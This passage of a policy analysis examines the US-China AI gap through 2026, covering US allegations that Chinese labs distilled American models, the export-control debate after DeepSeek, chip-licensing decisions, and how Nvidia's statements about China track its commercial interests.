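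The administration didn't want to condemn distillation or open models in general. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many American companies rely on open models. Kratsios therefore called ordinary distillation legitimate and objected to the "large-scale, covert" kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction would let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open models broadly.

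David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the "Kimi Panic" had to stop, and the startups' letter warned that a ban would entrench the large American developers. No ban had followed by early August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for testing models before release explicitly did not restrict open models after release, and that talks about limits on Chinese ones were continuing separately.

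November's chip limits could hurt Moonshot more than July's threats. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### The case for distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic had both made such accusations against Chinese developers earlier in 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios wrote in his 23 April memo that foreign developers used such campaigns to release models that only seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar reported that around the same time the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

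The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the most detailed official account of distillation in a joint advisory on 8 September. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They alleged that the companies had collected billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, spreading their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. Moonshot alone had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for K2 and K3. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged this but did not direct it.

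DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, so distillation can't have supplied much of the text these models first learned from. It could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools. Those stages need far fewer examples, and good ones are expensive to produce.

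Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that the agencies also argued that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. Buying the tokens can't have made much difference to that figure. At the $25 per million that Anthropic charged in April 2026, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000. DeepSeek would have saved more on research, which the $5.6 million never included, because it could have learned from answers that American companies had spent far more to make possible.

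Parts of the distillation case are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies listed Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled for R1 and a later model, but xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable for part of June, so Moonshot must have collected any Fable outputs for K3 before then or in the roughly two weeks between Fable's return and K3's launch. Two weeks would have been enough to copy some skills, though probably not to build most of a frontier model. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

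### Beijing's reply, and the case for efficiency

Moonshot did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment in July. China's foreign ministry had called the April accusations "groundless", and it used the same word in September. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave the most detailed reply on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

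The ministry also offered a parity claim as a defence. It argued that Chinese developers can't depend on copying, because they release their models very soon after American ones and some already lead the world. It's true that a company can't learn from a model that doesn't exist yet, so distillation alone can't put it ahead in every respect. But a company that copies quickly would also have a short lag, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for as long as it liked.

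Several analysts think Chinese engineers deserve more of the credit. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group pointed to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons. If the model compares each token with only 2,000 relevant ones, it needs about 200 million, or 25 times fewer (plus the work of picking them). Burke said Chinese developers had found such methods because they had fewer chips, and had cut the calculations about tenfold.

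This explains low prices better than high scores. But a developer could spend the savings on more training, and it could use efficient methods and distillation together. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited K3 mostly to talent, infrastructure and money. She also compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass a test, which may raise scores more than ability. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of how much distillation contributes, and Sokhansanj argued that policymakers should find out before they restrict anything.

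### Surprise, capability, price or valuation

The market effects of R1, V4 and K3 are the easiest to compare. The price comparison for K3 uses list prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). Those prices are from two months after K3's launch.

| | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Little-known company | Long-awaited model | Surprised many in Washington |
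| Measured lag | 130 days (Raschka) | 8 months (CAISI) | 95 days (Raschka) |
| Price compared with American rivals | About 5% | 12–14% | 60–75% |
| Chip shares beforehand | Nvidia at 33 times expected profits | Rising strongly | Doubled in six months, then fell |
| Chip index | −9.2% on 27 January 2025 | Little movement | −1.6% on 17 July 2026 |

Price is the weakest explanation. V4 undercut its rivals by far more than K3 did, and markets hardly noticed. Some commentators said K3 cost a tenth as much as American models, but the list prices don't support that for GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. (Fable 5 may have been dearer.)

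Surprise could explain all three cases, but this is hard to test because the main evidence that investors were surprised is that prices fell. There is slightly better evidence that Washington was surprised. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that K3 and a new Alibaba model had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks, "to the surprise of many in Washington". But K3 was still about three months behind, so Washington was partly reacting to a lead that looked smaller than it was.

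Differences in capability also fit the pattern, since R1 and K3 were closer to the frontier than V4, although their lags were estimated using different methods. K3.1 Pro would be a good test because it came even closer to the frontier. If chip shares barely moved after its launch on 23 October, capability alone can't explain what happened in July. Valuation and borrowed money explain why chip shares were so fragile in July, but not why they held up in April, when they were also rising fast.

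Three cases are too few to tell which of the four explanations is right. Suppose the factor behind each explanation were irrelevant and had a 50% chance of being present at any given release. The chance that a given factor would match the pattern of reaction, calm and reaction is 1 in 8, and the chance that at least one of the four would match is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%. So even if none of the explanations were true, we could easily find one that seemed to show why investors lost interest and then regained it.

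There is even less evidence about Washington, where K3 is the only release since R1 that clearly drew a quick public response from senior officials. K3 was the strongest Chinese model so far, but it also arrived after a change of advisers and months of complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weaker model might have drawn the same response that July.

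## How both sides of the export control debate used DeepSeek

In January 2025, critics and supporters of the chip controls both took DeepSeek's success as proof they had been right. Critics concluded the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly matched OpenAI anyway, or had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters concluded the controls had barely begun to take effect and should be tightened. On the evening of the selloff, Kahn reported the critics' case but argued it probably still made sense to restrict China's access to the best chips.

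On 13 January the Commerce Department moved to extend its chip controls by publishing the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have limited how many advanced chips dozens of them could buy. DeepSeek released R1 a week later. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, says that American policy swung in that week from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt".

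### The case that controls failed or backfired

Claiming that the export controls backfired means that Chinese developers are further along than they would have been without them, while claiming that the controls failed means only that the developers are in about the same place.

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that export controls had backfired. In the week before the selloff, she wrote in the Financial Times that China's gains in efficiency were "a direct response" to the controls. In February, Zhang (2025) wrote for Project Syndicate that the controls had spurred the innovations that would let Chinese firms challenge America's technology giants.

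Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that engineers with few chips have to find better methods, while those with plenty can improve a model by using more chips and so have little reason to use them carefully. It also raises the concern that China will eventually make leading chips itself and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods.

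There is good evidence that the export controls affected what DeepSeek worked on. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, the chip it replaced in China, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and many of DeepSeek's innovations suit slow connections. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which favours controls, accepts that DeepSeek chose this line of research because of the chips it had. Two researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also thought the controls had probably prompted some of the innovations. But the controls backfired only if DeepSeek built a better model than it would have built with better chips, and this evidence doesn't show that it did.

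In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider effect by counting how often programmers copied public language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

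The difference is about seven extra copies per project per year, and copies measure interest in open models rather than their quality. OpenAI also released ChatGPT a few weeks after the October 2022 controls, which could have changed what Chinese researchers studied. Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, argued in May 2026 that they had pushed China to replace American suppliers. Chinese companies supplied 35% of the country's chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and less than 15% before the controls. The group also cited an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 had cut the market value of the affected American companies by $158 billion, but that of the Chinese targets by only $18 billion.

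These figures reflect real costs, but they are weak evidence about whether the controls slowed Chinese AI. China also imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment, so it still depended heavily on foreign machines.

The group's more basic objection, which doesn't depend on DeepSeek, is that AI development has no finish line, so a lead of six or nine months would not decide a war. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view, that a temporary lead could become lasting because AI systems can help build better ones. People who disagree about this will disagree about the controls however large the gap is.

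### The case that controls had not yet taken effect

Within days of the selloff, Amodei published the best-known defence of the controls, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argued that cheaper training makes chips more valuable. Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million, but Amodei wrote that in practice developers spend the original sum and get a better model. Heim and Huang, in an article for ChinaTalk, call the first result the access effect, which helps followers reach a given level, and the second the performance effect, which helps whoever has the most chips exceed it.

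Amodei also denied that V3 was unusually cheap. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, so a similar model should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the time of V3. He also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, which he counted as another factor of two, so he expected it to cost about an eighth as much. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $45 million, V3's $5.6 million is about an eighth.

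The result depends on which model V3 is compared with. DeepSeek trained V3 with an eleventh of the chip-hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. If efficiency improves fourfold per year, five months accounts for a factor of only about 1.8, so either V3 was well ahead of the trend or Llama was well behind it. This comparison supports the critics' view that DeepSeek was exceptionally efficient, but it doesn't show that the controls were the reason.

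Supporters also argue that DeepSeek could have trained V3 even if the controls were basically sound. One reason is that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips by mid-2022, before the controls. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, suggests that DeepSeek may have developed its efficient methods on them. Finding a way to train a model with 2,000 chips may have required many more than 2,000.

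DeepSeek also benefited from a mistake in the rules. The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. According to CSIS, officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. But Nvidia could slow the connections of finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses inside them, and it produced the H800 with only minor changes to the H100. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022. The administration banned the H800 in October 2023, and in the meantime Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including some chips not used for AI.

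It is less clear whether DeepSeek also had banned chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, besides the A100s. Only the H100s, a fifth of the 50,000 newer chips, would definitely have been smuggled. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* found no technical evidence of evasion and calculated that DeepSeek's methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on the H800s DeepSeek said it used. The paper also warned that it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it.

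Chips keep working after a government bans new sales, so Chinese companies could go on using the data centres they already had. Heim and Huang wrote that each of these held tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building sites for hundreds of thousands. They expected the controls to matter later, when Chinese companies needed to expand or replace their sites, especially if new models required 100,000 chips to train.

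Finally, developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. Heim and Huang estimate that running models uses 60% to 80% of an AI company's compute. A company with 10,000 chips might use 7,000 to serve customers and 3,000 for research. If demand doubled, it would need 14,000 chips to serve everyone, so it would have to turn customers away even if it stopped all research. DeepSeek suspended new sign-ups after R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a chip shortage was far more likely.

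Supporters of export controls wanted to ban the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China in January 2025. RAND estimated that it has about one-seventh of the H100's processing power, which makes it poor for training. But when generating text, a chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, which the H20 does quickly.

CSIS added that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually an American one. It also thought that without the controls China might already have been ahead in AI, which is possible, but nobody can check it.

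Supporters didn't entirely agree about how constrained DeepSeek was. Amodei wrote that it was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies. Heim and Huang called the shortage of compute its primary constraint and quoted its founder, Liang Wenfeng: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." They also cited his estimate that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute for the same results. But Liang attributed half of that gap to less efficient use of data, which is unrelated to the embargo. His estimate also predates V3, which is hard to describe as four times less efficient than its rivals.

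### What evidence would count against each side

If export controls backfire because scarcity makes engineers more efficient, developers with plenty of chips should improve their efficiency more slowly. Amodei offered a counterexample: Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark and cost customers about a tenth as much. RAND similarly argued that if having less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. Liang's complaint about the embargo is also evidence against the backfire argument, although he might want more chips even if they made his engineers less inventive. A better test would be whether Chinese efficiency gains slow down when developers get better chips.

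The supporters' argument is harder to test because it can explain almost any result. Supporters can credit the controls for a large gap and blame a small one on loopholes or too little time. To make the argument testable, they need to say by what date the controls should show an effect. Amodei came closest to doing so. He wrote that several companies could build good reasoning models only because the technique was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as developers spent more. He also forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips. If a Chinese developer stayed close to the frontier through those years with far fewer chips, that would be evidence against his view.

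### The chip decisions of 2025 and 2026

American officials changed the rules several times after DeepSeek's rise, and they seldom gave the quality of Chinese models as a reason.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip with equally fast memory or connections. According to NVIDIA (2025), the government's reason was the risk that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, by Nellis and Freifeld, quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson who referred only to national and economic security. The article also reports that Chinese companies had been ordering more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek may have influenced the decision even though it was not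 among the government's stated reasons.

The leaders of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked in January for export controls on the H20. The committee's April report on DeepSeek recommended stronger controls and closer monitoring of Chinese progress, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025).

On 13 May the Commerce Department withdrew the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule covered the parameters of some advanced closed models as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites as reasons the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with the countries in the second tier. It doesn't mention DeepSeek. On the same day, the department warned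 companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

In July the administration reversed its decision to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip, and that refusing sales would only hurt Nvidia and send customers to its rivals. He also called the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where trade talks had taken place, though in June he had told Congress there was no such exchange. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reported these statements, and that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip". Moolenaar objected that the chip had played a significant role in DeepSeek's rise.

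Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Reuters that the administration had put the H20 in "the trade deal with the magnets", meaning China's exports of rare-earth magnets, according to The Sun Malaysia. China's commerce ministry denied this and said that Washington had acted on its own initiative (Wang, 2025, *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*). The administration may have wanted to present the sale as part of a bargain, while Beijing did not want to appear to have made concessions for it.

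In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) quoted an analyst who thought the government had first decided to allow the sales, then saw an opportunity to raise revenue from them. Bessent called the revenue-sharing deal a "beta test" for other industries. He also said the administration did not want Chinese technology to become the world's standard.

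On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, again in return for a payment. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the decision partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire opposed the sale and thought the concern was unfounded. In July, Lutnick had defended sales of the H20 by describing it as America's fourth-best chip and saying China would get "not our second best stuff, not even our third best", according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. That reasoning did not apply to the H200, which was Nvidia's second-best chip and had more than six times the H20's processing power.

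The table shows which reasons came up in 2025. A dash marks missing information.

| Decision | Quality of Chinese models | Chinese chips | Trade talks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April | No | No | Only afterwards | No |
| Diffusion rule withdrawn, May | No | No | No | No |
| H20 sales return, July | No | Yes | Yes | Nvidia's |
| 15% payment, August | No | Yes | — | The government's |
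| H200 approval, December | — | Yes, according to McGuire | — | Payment to the government |

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licence applications and began judging each one separately. The Internet Governance Project, which reported the change, linked it to the administration's wish to sell American technology around the world.

Many in Congress wanted the opposite. The group listed five bills in May:

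- RASA would extend the controls to chips that foreign customers use remotely.
- The SAFE Chips Act would write the licence requirement into law and deny advanced chips to adversaries.
- The GAIN AI Act would make sellers certify that American buyers come first.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would add congressional oversight of licences.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict exports of key goods used in manufacturing chips.

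American policy became stricter again in the second half of the year. Officials responded directly to a Chinese model in July, when they threatened Moonshot with sanctions after the launch of Kimi K3. Chow reported that many in Washington saw AI policy at a crossroads, but none of the three open questions he listed was about chip sales. Two were about access to American models and Chinese models, and the third was about promoting American technology abroad. The Commerce Department's November limits on remote access came out of the Nvidia scandal, so they had more to do with enforcement than with how good Chinese models were. They also did by regulation some of what RASA would do by law. A day later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China.

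### Did a shortage of compute hold Chinese developers back?

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Moonshot turned away paying customers three days after launching K3, which is harder to dismiss than a statement from a company that may like to blame its chips for trailing its rivals.

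No plausible export control could have stopped a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site, according to Epoch AI's comparison. But Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could still repeat V3's run in about 34 hours if H800s and H100s are equally fast and every chip works on the same job.

The difference between the two sites matters more for larger models. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and McGuire reports that the compute for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year. After two years of such growth, a run like Meta's would need about 544 million chip-hours. That would take nine months at Horinger and less than three weeks at Colossus 2, so the developer at Colossus 2 could make a dozen attempts in the time the developer at Horinger needed for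 one. Developers don't devote a whole site to one run, but the ratio between the two sites would be the same.

Chinese companies also use chips abroad. In March 2026, ByteDance was working with a Malaysian company on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to the Internet Governance Project. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the project would have roughly as much computing power as Horinger. American rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips but not to own them.

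Despite all this, the lag in models roughly halved between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's method, and UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed too. Amodei had guessed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major American developers, and he expected the difference to grow greatly. The fourteen-to-one ratio is much larger, so he was probably right about chips, although it compares two sites rather than two companies. His forecast that few companies would soon be able to build good reasoning models has so far been wrong, since DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were all still building them in 2026.

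Supporters of controls can reply that Chinese developers kept up by renting chips, smuggling them and distilling American models, and that they might have taken the lead without the controls. The first claim is plausible, and if it is true, stricter enforcement should widen the gap. Critics can point out that supporters have been saying since January 2025 that the effects would come later. The chip shortage clearly limits how many customers Chinese developers can serve, and probably how many experiments they can run, but it hadn't pushed their best models further behind by December 2026.

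The November limits on remote access should be a better test, because Moonshot expects much longer waits between major releases if it loses its overseas chips. A model released in early 2027 won't settle the question, since Moonshot could have done most of the training before the limits, but the model after that should.

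## Why Nvidia had reason to describe China as close behind

Nvidia had more money at stake in the export controls than almost any other company, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often described China as nearly level with the United States in AI. A small gap helps his case against the controls in Washington. If China has almost caught up despite them, the controls look futile. If China can also make good chips itself, selling it American ones looks harmless, or even useful, because Chinese developers would keep building on American technology.

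But some claims that China is close would also cost Nvidia sales.

| Claim | Case against export controls | Demand for Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are nearly as good | Stronger | Little effect, or higher if more people use AI |
| Chinese chips are nearly as good | Stronger | Lower, because customers have an alternative |
| Good models need few chips | Stronger | Lower, unless use grows enough to compensate |

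Nvidia benefits most if people believe that Chinese models are excellent and need large numbers of chips, and that Huawei is a dangerous rival whose chips are still worse than Nvidia's. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said roughly this since early 2025.

A rival's closeness can also be a reason to withhold chips from it. Combs reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* that when Huang called China "nanoseconds behind" in November 2025, the House committee on China replied that for years it had been "in Nvidia's backyard", and accused the company of helping a blacklisted Chinese firm. Nvidia's argument works only if China can manage without American chips.

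### Nvidia's answer to DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, the idea that good models need few chips threatened Nvidia. The company responded, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Nvidia calls DeepSeek an 'excellent AI advancement'*, by calling R1 a perfect example of test-time scaling, in which a model gives better answers by computing for longer when it replies. Nvidia counted this as a third way to improve models with more compute, besides the two main stages of training. It added that inference (running a finished model for users) requires "significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs". Nellis (2025) reported in *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* that DeepSeek was struggling that day to accommodate its new users, which helped Nvidia's argument.

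Nvidia also described the computing behind DeepSeek's work as "fully export control compliant". Evidence that DeepSeek had relied on smuggled chips would have given the US government a reason to tighten the rules.

Emphasizing inference was also risky for Nvidia because it was still selling China the H20, which Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, called "probably the best chip in the world for inference". He asked how long Washington would allow the sales, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard (2025). If DeepSeek's success meant that China needed many more Nvidia chips, then withholding them would hurt China. The US government restricted the H20 less than three months later, though it gave other reasons.

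Huang made the point about demand again on a call with investors in May, saying that reasoning models needed hundreds to thousands of times more tokens per task than earlier chatbots, according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). If a new method cuts the compute needed per token to a tenth, a task that uses 1,000 times as many tokens still needs 100 times as much compute. But a 300-word answer from a chatbot is about 400 tokens, and 1,000 times that would fill several novels. The upper end of Huang's range can only describe long jobs in which a model plans, searches and uses tools, which most people's questions to R1 did not involve.

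### The money at stake

Nvidia's annual report gives revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, in a note called *Segment Information*.

| Year ending in January | China, including Hong Kong | Total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, including chips for video games, and some of the goods went to other countries. In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had gone from 95% of the Chinese market to nothing (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). The figures are compatible with his statement because he was talking about AI chips sold in China.

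The losses from the H20 restriction are easier to isolate. In the quarter ending in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use, because the H20 had no market outside China. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter, a rate of about $32 billion a year.

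On the May call, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company believed the whole Chinese market would grow to nearly $50 billion. Minutes later, Huang said that "the $50 billion China market is effectively closed to US industry", as if it were already that big. Nvidia would have had to share the market with Huawei and others, so $50 billion is more than it could have expected to earn there.

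During a chip shortage, Nvidia can sell most of its chips outside China, so it loses less by staying out of that market. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, to $115.8 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, published by the state-owned Global Times, that only $2.4 billion of that, about 2%, came from data-centre products shipped to China. Still, $50 billion a year from China would be worth about a tenth of Nvidia's sales.

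### What Huang said, and what Nvidia wanted

Huang's descriptions of the gap often came in the middle of a dispute over policy.

| Date | Huang's description | Subject | Nvidia's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | "Not behind"; "right behind us" | Chips or models, depending on the report | Change the rules on AI exports, three weeks after the H20 restriction |
| June 2025 | Nvidia "a generation ahead" of Huawei | Chips | Restrictions will hand the market to Huawei |
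| September 2025 | "Nanoseconds behind us" | AI technology and chipmaking | Let American companies compete in China |
| Late October 2025 | "We are well ahead today" | The whole industry | More energy, and more developers using American technology |
| 5 November 2025 | "Going to win", then "nanoseconds behind" | The whole industry | Allow sales of Blackwell chips, which the White House had just refused |
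| July 2026 | Models "excellent", but no threat to American companies | Models | Don't ban Chinese open models |

In April, according to King and Hordern (2025) in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*, Huang said "China is not behind", then asked whether China was ahead and answered that it was "right behind us". The answer corrects his first statement, since a country that is right behind is still behind. But Cove's article, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*, had "right behind" in the headline and "not behind" in the line below it, so a reader could take away either claim.

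Reports also differed on what he meant. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CEO says China is not far behind the U.S.* took him to be talking mainly about chips, while Axios later described the remark as being about models. He had singled out Huawei, which suggests he meant chips, but he was also speaking about AI in general and may not have been distinguishing between the two. The difference matters because Chinese models were months behind at most, whereas Chinese chips were several times weaker and much scarcer.

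In September Huang appeared on BG2, a technology and investment podcast. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the US needs to 'go compete'* reports that he called China a formidable and "underregulated" competitor and argued that Nvidia's presence there benefited both countries. By then, Nvidia's sales in China faced obstacles from Beijing as well as Washington. Nvidia had paused production of its H20 chip in August after the Chinese government raised security concerns, and China's internet regulator had reportedly told some of the largest technology companies not to buy a different Nvidia chip made specially for them.

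At an Nvidia conference in Washington in late October, Huang said America could lose the race but was "well ahead today". A week later, on 5 November, he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that he cited the prospect of "50 new regulations" from American states and Beijing's energy subsidies for companies that used Chinese chips. Later that day he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win.

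The prediction and the October remark are compatible, since a country can lead today and lose later. Still, within a week Huang went from expressing confidence to predicting defeat, and the main change for Nvidia was a setback in Washington. On 4 November, the day before the interview, the White House press secretary confirmed that the administration wasn't interested in selling Blackwell chips to China. Huang may also simply have been irritated, and the quick correction suggests he said more than he meant to.

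After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models because they seemed so good. Nvidia now faced a different danger, as a small gap was becoming an argument for more controls. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang still called the models excellent, but said there was "zero possibility" of China running American companies off the road. He also rejected the idea of a race "with an endpoint". That is consistent with April 2025, when he had called it an "infinite race", but hard to reconcile with his November remark about winning, since a race without an endpoint can't be won.

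He was clear about Nvidia's interest. He said that good AI from anywhere means more use, and that more use means "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*).

Huang's statements about China have fit Nvidia's interests rather well each time, including when those interests changed. He hasn't always made China sound as strong as possible. He called Nvidia a generation ahead of Huawei while arguing against restrictions, and in 2026 he played down the threat from Chinese models. He may still be right, but that fit is a reason to look for better evidence about the gap than his word.

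### Nvidia's chips and Huawei's

Huang's most important factual claim was that China could make AI chips. On the May 2025 call, he said US policy assumed it could not, and he called that assumption "clearly wrong". He was right if he meant only that China makes some, since Huawei was already selling them. But the policy question is how good the chips are and how many there are.

McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans in December 2025. Nvidia's best chip could do about five times as many calculations per second as Huawei's, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Huawei's plans showed that its main chips for 2026 would be slightly weaker by this measure than its existing best, the Ascend 910C. It did not plan to offer anything stronger than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. McGuire attributes this to the controls on chipmaking equipment,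 which have kept China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, on a production process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. When Huang made his remarks in April, Huawei was starting to ship a system that many considered competitive with Nvidia's. It used 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, or about five times as many, which is consistent with each chip being about a fifth as powerful. Huawei would therefore have looked closer to Nvidia in a comparison of systems than in a comparison of individual chips.

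Such a strategy requires an enormous number of chips. McGuire multiplied each chip's computing power by the number each company might make. For Nvidia, he started from Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025. For Huawei, he used two sets of assumptions. The table shows the more generous set, which doubles the highest public estimates for 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
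|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output | 4.5 million chips | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's output | 0.8 million chips | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

If Huawei made 40% as many chips as Nvidia in 2027, it would produce only 2% as much computing power. Under McGuire's less generous assumption, Huawei would make half that many chips, and the share would fall to 1%.

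McGuire supports the controls, and his figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts that assume both companies keep to their plans. But most of the simplifications he lists favour Huawei. For example, he used advertised performance, although DeepSeek's researchers had found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's older H100 in practice. He also left out other chipmakers, and Google alone would add far more to the American total than Huawei's smaller rivals would add to the Chinese one.

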